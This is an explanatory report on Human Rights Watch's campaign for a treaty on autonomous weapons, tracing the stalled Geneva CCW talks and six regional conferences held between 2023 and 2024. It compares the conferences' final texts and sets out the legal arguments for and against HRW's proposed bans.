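# Human Rights Watch and the regional conferences on autonomous weapons, 2023–2024

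## Human Rights Watch and the stalled talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapons system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Since 2014 governments have debated whether such weapons require new international law, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW). Human Rights Watch, an international nongovernmental organisation that documents abuses in peace and war, wants governments to negotiate a binding treaty. It pressed that case in connection with six conferences that governments held outside the Geneva talks between February 2023 and April 2024. There is still no treaty. In November 2026 the convention's 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

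### What makes a weapon autonomous

After a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors, such as cameras or radar, pass what they detect to software. The software compares this with a stored "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person, and the weapon fires on a match without anyone approving the shot. Davison explained in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that the target sets off the strike and the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC (2026) still uses essentially this definition, which many governments share.

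Some weapons that fit the definition have been in service for years. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gives the example of the American Phalanx, a gun system that defends warships against incoming missiles. Armed forces have mostly used such weapons against military objects, in places with few civilians, with someone on hand to switch them off. Campaigners fear something like a drone that searches a town for people whose heat or shape fits a profile and kills them on its own. Human Rights Watch expects police forces as well as armies to use such machines, which is why it brings human rights law into a debate that diplomats have mostly based on the law of war.

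At the Geneva talks in 2021, India, Israel and Russia insisted on covering only "lethal" autonomous weapons, while most delegations wanted to drop the word because a weapon that does not kill can still break the law of war. This account comes from Bruun's chapter *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Many delegations thought the group needed a shared description of the weapons before it could regulate them, but Chile thought that could wait until treaty negotiations began. If the definition has to come first, governments that oppose the whole project have one more thing to object to.

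### Human Rights Watch and the coalition it helped to found

Human Rights Watch worked on older weapons before it took up autonomous ones. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, it described more than thirty years of research and advocacy on the harm that landmines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and other arms do to civilians. On 19 November 2012 it published "Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots", a 50-page report written with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. The report called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively.

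Human Rights Watch based its argument on two rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians. The organisation held that a machine would struggle to do so where the two mingle, because it cannot interpret small behavioural cues as people do. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, a judgment that varies from case to case. The organisation was also concerned about accountability, because a court may have nobody it can fairly convict if a weapon does something its operator could neither predict nor control.

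Whether software can tell a farmer from a fighter depends partly on how good the software becomes, but the accountability problem would remain even after a great deal of technical progress. On the related question of whether a machine could judge a threat in policing, Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that it "seems unlikely" that one will ever read people as well as a person does. The United States has argued in Geneva that autonomy could in some cases make attacks more accurate and so improve on human conduct.

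In October 2012, a month before the report came out, Human Rights Watch and six other nongovernmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now known as Stop Killer Robots. The coalition launched publicly in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, and by 2024 it had more than 270 member organisations in 70 countries. Human Rights Watch is a member and endorses the coalition's call for a treaty, but it publishes its own research and makes its own statements to governments.

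Human Rights Watch and the coalition are easy to confuse because they shared a leading figure. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition from its founding until 2021. By 2023 she was advocacy director of Human Rights Watch's arms division and spoke to governments in that role. Her colleague Bonnie Docherty was both a senior researcher in the arms division and a lecturer on law at the Harvard clinic in 2023. The clinic has co-published most of the two dozen or more reports on autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch has issued since 2012. By January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* page listed Docherty as senior arms adviser. Steve Goose directed the arms division when "Losing Humanity" appeared.

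### How one objection stops a proposal

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework for protocols that each deal with a type of weapon. Its supporters often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the natural product of the Geneva talks. In November 2013 the member states, then numbering 117, agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in May 2014. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the work. The name is somewhat misleading, since every member state may take part and diplomats do much of the talking. The group cannot make law. The member states give it a mandate, which sets out what it may work on, and it reports back to their annual meeting or to the review conference they hold about every five years.

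The members decide by consensus at each of these stages. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), another joint report with the Harvard clinic, quotes a UN legal opinion from 2005 that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A text can therefore pass if the governments that dislike it stay silent, but any one of them can block it by objecting, however many others are in favour.

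A single member state can block a treaty at any stage of the Geneva talks, even if most members want to negotiate one. When the chair of the expert group recommends negotiations in a draft report, the delegations go through the draft paragraph by paragraph. If one of them objects and will not give way, the chair can weaken the paragraph until the objection is dropped, delete it, or move it into a chair's summary, which the chair issues alone and which commits nobody. The remaining text goes to the member states, who write the next mandate, and a single objection can again keep the word "negotiate" out. If they did agree to negotiate, a single objection could still block the finished protocol.

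*Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), Elvira Rosert's policy brief for IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, traces the practice of deciding by consensus to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later conferences treated this as a precedent. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that it was not one and that the members were free to choose another procedure. They have continued to decide by consensus, so the "rule" is more a settled habit than a binding provision.

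### The record from 2014 to early 2023

In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that people, not machines, remain responsible for using them, and that staying within the law requires some degree of interaction between human and machine, though they do not specify how much. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, published by Just Security in March 2023, Docherty and Wareham called the principles the last substantive agreement to come out of the CCW meetings. SIPRI's accounts of the next three years contain nothing that contradicts this.

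In 2021 the group met for twenty days, more than in any earlier year, to prepare for the review conference that December. Its Belgian chair proposed that governments first record their common ground in a political declaration and then work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States found the draft declaration too far-reaching. Some delegations disliked the word "instrument" because it suggested a treaty, and Russia wanted only to renew the old mandate. The group agreed on only a few bare paragraphs, and the rest became a chair's summary. The review conference then gave the group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Sixteen governments, among them Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, complained in a joint statement, saying that states should invoke the consensus practice "responsibly and seldom".

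Half of the ten days fell in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's delegation protested that sanctions had kept its experts from flying to Geneva and would not let the meeting adopt its agenda. After two days of this, the Brazilian chair made the session informal, which meant delegations could not decide anything. Human Rights Watch considers the week largely wasted. Boulanin is a little kinder in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the following year's SIPRI chapter under the same title, because delegations could at last discuss one another's written proposals once the usual procedures no longer applied.

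The July session was formal again, and it began with a draft report that collected the common elements of those proposals. Russia, sometimes with support from Cuba and India, spent much of the time on points of procedure. Russia and India also tried to stop nongovernmental organisations from commenting on the draft, until the chair ruled against them. By the last day delegations had cut most of the substance from the text, leaving a recommendation that the group should "intensify" its consideration of the proposals in 2023. Boulanin records in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that most governments had wanted twenty days of meetings for that year but got ten.

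Human Rights Watch is broadly right to blame the deadlock on a few major military powers, particularly Russia, but the record is more complicated. Cuba also objected to the drafts, though it is not a major military power. It appears on Bruun's list of governments that want a binding treaty, so a wish to avoid one can hardly explain its objections. The United States obstructed the talks in a different way from Russia. It made its own proposals and accepted that they might be compatible with banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, an approach that most governments favoured by 2022. But it would not agree that the result should be law, and the head of its delegation kept saying that "form should follow function". If Russia had stayed silent, the group would probably have produced a fuller text, though quite possibly a voluntary one.

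Governments agreed more easily in New York than in Geneva. On 21 October 2022 Austria read out a statement on behalf of 70 states in the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) described their common ground as prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulating the others, and it called for "internationally agreed rules and limits". The signatories included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China, India, Israel or Russia.

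Article 36, a British nongovernmental organisation that works on weapons law, acknowledged in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* that the drafters had aimed for wide appeal and had avoided contentious matters, including whether the outcome had to be legally binding. The 70 states did not intend to leave the Geneva talks, since they urged the expert group to make progress, but they also welcomed a regional conference that Costa Rica had announced. Human Rights Watch considered this too little. Within three weeks it published *An Agenda for Action*, which urged governments to negotiate a treaty in another forum. In March 2023, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, Wareham told the expert group that it had become "a convenient talk shop".

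By then the first of the six conferences had taken place, in Costa Rica on 23–24 February 2023. Luxembourg followed in April, Trinidad and Tobago on 5–6 September and the Philippines in December. Sierra Leone held the fifth in April 2024, and Austria held the last in Vienna on 29–30 April. One reason to meet outside Geneva was impatience with the talks there. "We cannot wait any longer," Costa Rica's vice minister Christian Guillermet-Fernández told campaigners shortly before the first conference, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*. Another was that many Caribbean states do not belong to the CCW and so had no say in its decisions. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) counted their entry into the debate among the main gains of the Costa Rica meeting.

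## The six conferences and what their final texts say

The conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone each ended with a communiqué or declaration, a text that the governments present adopt together. Such a text records what those governments want, and others can hold them to it, though it is not law. Austria ended the Vienna conference with a chair's summary, which, as in Geneva, needs nobody else's approval. The meetings in Luxembourg and the Philippines ended without a joint text.

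The difference between a communiqué and a host's summary matters when counting supporters of a treaty. If thirty governments adopt a communiqué, all thirty have taken a position. A host's summary of a meeting of 144 countries is good evidence of what the host wants, but weaker evidence of what the other countries want. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) says that "most" of the five meetings before Vienna issued communiqués calling for a treaty, which is correct, though only three of the five did.

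### Costa Rica, 23–24 February 2023

Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local nongovernmental organisation, held the first conference just outside San José. Nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean sent representatives. Docherty and Wareham, writing for Just Security, listed 13 observer countries, including Russia, the United States, Austria and the Philippines. Austria and the Philippines later held their own conferences. Either Russia or the United States could have blocked the final text in Geneva, but they were only observers in Costa Rica, where the region's governments adopted the text themselves.

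Human Rights Watch had a larger recorded role at the San José conference than at any of the other five. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2023) told the governments what harm such weapons could do and urged them to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Kantack, a Harvard law student who was in San José that week, recalled that Costa Rica let nongovernmental organisations make statements and sit on panels. Over the three days before the conference, Stop Killer Robots held its own meeting in San José with 68 campaigners from 29 countries.

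The governments named their text the Belén Communiqué, after the place where they met. They pledged to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument "with prohibitions and regulations", to work towards common positions, and to cooperate with civil society and academics. They did not follow Docherty's advice to leave the CCW. According to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, they planned to develop recommendations for the CCW and other multilateral forums, and recalled that a group of states had already drafted a sixth protocol to the convention.

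Sources give different figures for how many governments endorsed the communiqué. Article 36 and several others give 33, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) gives 32, and Human Rights Watch wrote "more than 30". The most likely explanation is that some counted every state in the region and others counted only the governments that took part. Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 independent states. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) credits 33 states with the communiqué but names only 29 from the region as participants, leaving out Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Some or all of these four may have endorsed the text without attending, which would account for a total from 30 to 33. None of these sources lists the endorsers, so "more than 30" is the safest figure. It also fits Human Rights Watch's other phrase, "nearly every country",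 which suggests a total below 33.

The Ibero-American Summit, whose members include Spain and Portugal, endorsed the communiqué in March 2023, as the ICRC noted.

### Luxembourg, 25–26 April 2023

The Luxembourg conference was public, free to attend and not focused on any particular region, though Human Rights Watch counts it among the "regional meetings". The country's Directorate of Defence organised it in the town of Esch-sur-Alzette, and the defence minister, François Bausch, hosted it. Its purpose was partly domestic. According to the Directorate's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference* (2023), the government had set up a working group in July 2022 to decide Luxembourg's position, and it hoped the discussions would help. Because Luxembourg had not yet settled its own position, it could not credibly press others for a joint text.

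Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the keynote speech. Five panels followed on politics, military uses, regulation, technology and ethics. Participants included soldiers, companies, researchers, campaigners and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC. The programme covered the military case more fully than the Costa Rican conference had. Participants examined the claim that autonomous weapons might "better protect civilians", and some argued for a better understanding of how armed forces should introduce autonomy.

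Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023* (2023) reports that most participants wanted agreement soon on "an operative or legal framework", a phrase that could include voluntary rules. It calls the meeting "less ambitious" than the one in Costa Rica. Neither Article 36 nor the Luxembourg government mentions any part played by Human Rights Watch.

### Trinidad and Tobago, 5–6 September 2023

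The crime and security agency of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of 15 members, hosted the third conference. It ran the meeting with Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general and two nongovernmental partners: Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the campaign. CARICOM governments attended, along with observer countries, the ICRC, UN agencies and regional bodies such as the Caribbean Court of Justice. In its press release, CARICOM (2023) named Human Rights Watch only as one of many supporters of a treaty and did not list it among the participants. As far as the record shows, Human Rights Watch's connection to the meeting was through Stop Killer Robots, which it had helped to found.

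On the second day the governments adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes their commitment to work towards a treaty. It would ban "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, ban weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulate other autonomous weapons.

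The two bans closely match what the ICRC had requested. In *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech to the conference, the ICRC's regional director urged the governments to adopt a strong declaration and asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and another on those "designed or used to target humans directly" (Orr, 2023). Stop Killer Robots wanted much the same. The governments had heard from organisations with a firm view, one of which was helping to run the event, and adopted most of what they wanted. The commitment is still the governments' own, but this influence helps to explain why the text is more precise than the Belén Communiqué.

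Other parts of the declaration reflect local worries. The governments warned that criminals and terrorists could acquire autonomous weapons, and drew attention to the effects on policing and border security. Richards (2023), in *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"*, connected this concern with a rise in murders in Jamaica, the Bahamas and Trinidad and Tobago. The declaration also addresses discrimination based on race, religion, gender and other status.

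### The Philippines, 13–14 December 2023

The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs organised the Manila meeting, held in neighbouring Makati, with the defence ministry and the nongovernmental organisation Nonviolence International Southeast Asia. The department invited countries from across the Indo-Pacific. On the first day it spoke of "more than 30 countries", but its *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023), issued after the meeting, puts attendance at 24 states from the region and 5 observers. Sixteen international civil society organisations also attended.

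The panels covered the technology, the legal and ethical problems, and the choice between voluntary measures and a treaty. Palau's vice president, Uduch Sengebau Senior, asked for more attention to the concerns of small island states, including possible damage to the marine environment, which had hardly come up in the Geneva debate. The organisers put Docherty on the law and ethics panel but gave only a Harvard affiliation, so the appearance is not clear evidence that Human Rights Watch itself was involved.

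The governments adopted nothing. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs had planned from the start to produce a summary report of the participants' views, and the Philippines later presented the participants' concerns to diplomats at a side event in Geneva, according to *Philippines Elevates Voices from Indo-Pacific on the Issue of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the Philippine Mission in Geneva. The Philippines, which hosted the meeting, backed the draft sixth protocol to the CCW. The meeting is evidence that Indo-Pacific governments were interested in the subject, but not that 24 of them wanted a treaty.

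### Sierra Leone, 17–18 April 2024

Sierra Leone hosted members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown for the first African conference on autonomous weapons. The organisers stated the result they hoped for in the theme, which described "a path towards the negotiation of a legally binding instrument". President Julius Maada Bio gave the keynote address. Neither Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* nor the communiqué itself mentions a role for Human Rights Watch.

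ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) commits the governments' representatives to support the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with "specific prohibitions and regulations". The text cites the Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration, and uses the campaign's term "digital dehumanization", meaning the reduction of people to data points.

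Much of the reasoning, however, comes from West Africa's experience of armed conflict and terrorism, which the representatives blamed partly on poor international control of the arms trade. They feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and sell, and would reach "transnational criminal networks, terrorists, and other non-state armed groups". They also worried about a regional arms race and damage to economic and political integration.

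In the weakest commitment, the representatives endorsed "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", which implies that ECOWAS did not yet have one. They agreed that there should be a treaty but left most of its content to be decided later.

### Austria, 29–30 April 2024

Eleven days later Austria opened the largest of the six conferences, in Vienna's Hofburg palace. More than 1,000 people came, including delegates from 144 countries. The foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone spoke, and Pope Francis sent a message. Austria chose diplomats from three of the earlier host countries, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, to moderate panels.

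Human Rights Watch reported that it attended the Vienna conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists speakers and statements from Stop Killer Robots, Article 36 and Amnesty International, among others, but none from Human Rights Watch. Its known contributions are therefore its attendance and the press release it published on 2 May.

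The same list includes statements by China, Russia and the United States, so the attendance figure is a poor measure of support. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) treats the wide participation as a clear sign of "growing consensus" that binding rules are urgently needed. Governments that oppose a treaty also attend conferences about it, often to argue against it. Human Rights Watch was more careful, describing the outcome as a chair's summary issued by the host.

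Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, quotes Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, as finding a "strong convergence" in the closing summary of the Vienna conference. This was on prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully or are "ethically unacceptable", and on regulating all others. Reaching Critical Will instead names Austria's disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, as the speaker in the closing session. Either way, the summary was Austria's assessment of the discussion, and the 144 countries did not vote on it or adopt it.

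Austria's assessment had some basis, since Klare also found near-universal agreement, in the public statements and panels, that using such weapons in battle without persistent human control would be incompatible with law and morality. But the organisers acknowledged that the conference had reached no conclusion on how to regulate the weapons, and the delegations disagreed about where to negotiate. The summary also "affirms our strong commitment" to work for "an international legal instrument". Because the participants did not adopt the summary, "our" does not bind Russia or the United States and cannot be taken as a record of their views.

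Austria sent the summary to the UN secretary-general as material for a report on autonomous weapons. The chair of the Geneva expert group told the Vienna conference that the earlier meetings had been "of immense value" to the debate, according to the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*.

### The texts compared

| Conference | Adopted by states or issued by the host | Calls for a binding treaty | Requires meaningful human control | Bans weapons that target people | Cites human rights law | Names a forum or deadline |
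|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica (Belén Communiqué) | Adopted by states | Yes | Calls it "paramount" | No explicit ban | Yes | CCW and "other multilateral fora"; no timetable |
| Luxembourg | No joint text | – | – | – | – | – |
| Trinidad and Tobago (CARICOM Declaration) | Adopted by states | Yes | Yes; seeks a ban on weapons without it | Yes; seeks an explicit ban | Covers discrimination and policing; the press release names human rights law | Encourages work in the UN General Assembly and similar forums |
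| Philippines | No joint text; host planned a report | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sierra Leone (Freetown Communiqué) | Adopted by states | Yes | Calls it "critical" | No explicit ban | Yes | Neither |
| Austria (chair's summary) | Issued by the host | Yes, as a commitment to a "legal instrument" | "Human control must prevail" | No explicit ban; "a most pressing ethical issue" | Yes | No agreed forum |

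The three adopted texts differ most on weapons that target people. Only the Caribbean governments explicitly asked for a ban on them. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) infers from the word "prohibitions" that the Belén governments would probably like one too. Some of them may, but a government could accept "prohibitions and regulations" and intend to ban only weapons that already break the law of war. The Freetown phrase "specific prohibitions" is ambiguous in the same way.

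Austria's view lies somewhere between the two. In its submission to the UN secretary-general, Austria (2024) proposed prohibiting weapons that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". A government could try to argue under this wording that its own system respected human dignity, whereas the CARICOM wording would make every autonomous weapon aimed at people illegal.

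All three groups of governments endorsed meaningful human control, but they used the idea differently. The Port of Spain text makes its absence a ground for banning a weapon. The other two texts include it among the reasons for wanting a treaty but not in the list of commitments. Connolly (2024), in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the passages side by side as proof of the idea's "central importance". That is reasonable, but the passages don't prove that the governments agree on what meaningful human control requires. The Freetown text, for instance, has no test of how much human control would be enough.

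Human rights law has a firmer place in these texts than it had in Geneva, as Human Rights Watch wanted. The West African representatives listed it among the bodies of law that a treaty should strengthen. Unlike Human Rights Watch, though, the Caribbean and West African governments were at least as concerned about gangs and insurgents as about armies and police forces. That concern suggests a need for controls on trade and transfer as well as limits on use.

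No group of governments set a forum or a date for negotiations. The Caribbean governments came closest to naming a forum, but they encouraged only "engagement" in the General Assembly, which could mean no more than debate. The West African representatives noted the UN secretary-general's call to finish a treaty but left out his 2026 deadline. Austria endorsed that deadline, but only on its own behalf, in its national submission.

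Fewer than fifty governments endorsed the three adopted texts, including the members of ECOWAS. CARICOM's independent members all belong to the region that met in Costa Rica, so the Port of Spain declaration added few countries, if any, though it made the demand more exact. None of the endorsers is among the ten countries that Docherty and Wareham named in Just Security as investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons, which include China, India, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States.

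## The treaty Human Rights Watch argued for

In San José, Docherty asked governments for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that by their nature apply force without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but their users would have to keep them under meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch repeated the proposal, with more legal detail, in its May 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general.

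### What the treaty would require

The treaty would apply to every weapon that uses sensors to select and engage targets, including many that Human Rights Watch does not want to ban. The organisation chose this wide scope so that no such weapon, present or future, would escape review. The treaty's two bans would cover development and production as well as use, and would apply "under any circumstances", including in peacetime and to police forces. Human Rights Watch also suggested reporting duties, verification and regular meetings of the member states, and supported an ICRC proposal that governments punish violations under their own criminal law.

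The treaty would include a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, which would guide the interpretation of its other provisions. Human Rights Watch divides this control into three components. The decision-making component requires the operator to understand how the weapon works. The technological component requires the weapon to be predictable and reliable. The operational component limits where and for how long the weapon may operate. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch added the operator's ability to intervene and limits on the types of target.

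One objection is that the term is too vague to be law. The components specify the kinds of limit a government must set but not the amounts, so two armies could both claim to comply while one lets a drone search for ten minutes and the other for ten hours. Diplomats in Geneva have settled on a looser phrase. In a working paper for the CCW (2025), a group of delegations noted "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch defends keeping its main obligation general as a way to close unforeseen loopholes. The law of war also forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and armies have to apply that rule. But vagueness is a bigger problem in a ban than in a general duty, because a manufacturer needs to know before building a weapon whether it will be illegal.

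### The case against targeting people

Human Rights Watch based its argument from dignity on the premise that every person has a worth that anyone who kills must take into account. It argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, so people who let a machine determine who dies treat the victims as objects. Docherty quoted Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, who wrote that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

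One objection is that a bullet does not understand life either, and a person still decides to launch an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch answers by drawing on Heyns, who held that a human being must take responsibility for each life lost. A person who launches a drone without knowing whom it will kill cannot easily do that. But a gunner who shells a distant trench may not know whom the shells will kill either, and Human Rights Watch is not proposing to ban artillery.

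The dignity argument also conflicts with the American claim that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. Human Rights Watch replies that it objects to the process of killing and would still object if the machines made no mistakes. This is consistent, but if such weapons spared civilians, a government that accepted the argument would have to give up that benefit. Human Rights Watch thinks governments are extremely unlikely ever to face that choice.

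The argument about discrimination relies more on evidence. Docherty warned that even neutral-looking criteria in a target profile, such as weight or heat, can carry the biases of programmers and society. A government could also discriminate deliberately by choosing skin colour as a criterion or treating beards as a sign of young men of military age. The 2025 report cites tests of three commercial AI systems that guessed people's gender. Their error rates for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 percent, but for darker-skinned women they exceeded 20 percent in one system and 34 percent in the other two.

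Those systems analysed faces and were not weapons, so the figures show that the risk is real but not how large it is. The United States wants to reduce bias rather than ban the weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) defended a promise to "minimize" unintended bias in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, arguing that nobody can eliminate it. Both worked for the Pentagon, and Steene had helped to develop the declaration. Human Rights Watch doubts that more testing and data will always help. It describes an experiment in which a model predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards and so misjudged a person travelling backwards in one, and more data only increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction.

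A ban on targeting people would also go beyond the existing law of war, which lets soldiers attack enemy combatants. A government could fairly ask why it should give up a weapon that attacked only them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the best reply, which is that the law protects combatants who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. This practical argument for a ban does not depend on anyone's view of dignity.

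### The case for human control

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported from the Geneva talks. Docherty and Wareham had already argued in Just Security that this law was "written for humans and not machines". Each of Human Rights Watch's remaining arguments concerns this disagreement.

On distinction, Docherty applied the point about missed human cues to wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. Existing law already forbids using a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, so the Russian and American position has some force if the software is that poor. Human Rights Watch's factual premise fails if the software becomes very good, and progress in AI threatens this premise more than any other part of the organisation's case.

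The argument about proportionality is less open to objection. The legal test is what a reasonable commander, using experience, ethics and common sense, would have decided about a particular attack at a particular time. Docherty argued that nobody can program a machine in advance for every situation it might meet. A government can reply that the commander makes the judgment when launching the weapon. That reply works for a gun that guards an empty stretch of sea for an hour, because little will change in that time, but not for a drone that searches a town all day, since children may leave school and fill the street long after the launch. The argument therefore strongly supports limits on time and place, but gives weaker support to a ban on a whole class of weapons.

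Human rights law sets a stricter test for policing, where officers may use lethal force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Docherty argued that a machine would struggle with all three because it might misread a threat, could not weigh how much force to use, and could not persuade someone to surrender. Protests would be especially difficult, because peaceful demonstrators may carry mock weapons or wear gas masks.

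Existing law already forbids unnecessary killing by the police. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, went further in 2020, writing that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly. But its 2019 comment on the right to life left an exception for autonomous weapons whose use governments have shown to be compatible with that right. Human Rights Watch's treaty would add to the law by removing that exception for weapons that target people.

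The last argument is that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, which the existing rules on commanders do little to close. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. But an operator may be unable to foresee what a machine will do, and nobody can punish a machine. Suing the manufacturer may not help either, because American courts generally protect a defence contractor that built equipment to government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew of.

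Governments that oppose a treaty can argue that the state remains responsible whatever its weapons do. Human Rights Watch replies that victims have a right to see serious violations prosecuted as well as to receive compensation. It accepts that a court could convict someone who used an autonomous weapon with clear criminal intent, so the accountability gap concerns unforeseen killings. Soldiers who make honest mistakes often escape conviction too, but autonomous weapons would make such cases more common. A duty of human control would help by ensuring that somebody could foresee the result.

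### Three weapons under the proposed rules

A warship's automatic missile defence, such as the Phalanx, falls within the treaty because it uses sensors to select and fire at targets. The ban on targeting people would not cover it, since its target profile describes a fast incoming object. The ban on weapons that inherently lack human control probably would not cover it either, provided that the crew understand it, switch it on only when they expect an attack and can switch it off. The duties for permitted weapons would then apply. It is unclear how much control a crew has when a missile is seconds away, and whether a gun that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile has "targeted people". The ICRC's proposed wording would help with the second question, because it depends on whether a person's presence triggers the weapon or the target profile represents a person.

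The ban on targeting people clearly covers a drone that identifies people by their heat signature and fires without approval. Human Rights Watch's submission lists heat, weight and sound as data that such weapons use to select people. The drone would be illegal even if it were accurate and its operator confined it to one trench for ten minutes. It is less clear whether the ban covers a drone that can hunt either tanks or people. The submission describes weapons that "always rely" on such data to select human targets, and a manufacturer could say that this drone does so only sometimes. The ICRC would prohibit weapons "designed or used" that way, which would at least make it illegal to switch the drone to hunting people.

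An armed border sentry, a fixed gun that detects people approaching a frontier, would be just as illegal if it fired by itself. The ban on targeting people would apply even though the sentry stays in one place and may behave very predictably. If a guard has to choose the target and approve each shot, the sentry is outside the treaty's definition. A sentry that fires unless the guard cancels within a few seconds is harder to classify. The ban should apply because the machine has selected the target and started the attack, but its owner would say that the guard was in control. Both sides could draw arguments from Human Rights Watch's components.

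The sentry also shows why the organisation wanted a treaty that applied beyond armed conflict. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft then under discussion in Geneva, defined only "lethal" autonomous weapons, and a phrase in square brackets tied the definition to the scope of the CCW, which deals with armed conflict. A sentry that fired rubber bullets at migrants in peacetime could fall outside the definition on both counts.

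### Voluntary declarations

On 16 February 2023, a week before the San José conference, governments at a summit in The Hague issued a "call to action" on military AI, and the United States presented a separate political declaration. Neither is binding. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that more than 60 countries backed the Hague text, while Docherty and Wareham cited a Dutch list of 57.

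REAIM (2023), the Hague text named after the summit on responsible AI in the military domain, invites governments to develop national strategies, train people and share good practice. It recognises that AI might reduce harm to civilians and that adopting it too slowly "may result in a military disadvantage". It does not contain the word "weapon". According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), the purpose was to move responsible use up the political agenda. This modest aim helps to explain why both China and the United States could sign.

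The American declaration is more specific. Its final version, from November 2023, contains ten measures. Among other things, governments should have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, define each system's uses, test it rigorously, train its users and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Several of these measures resemble Human Rights Watch's components of human control. But the declaration does not prohibit any weapons, and each government judges its own compliance.

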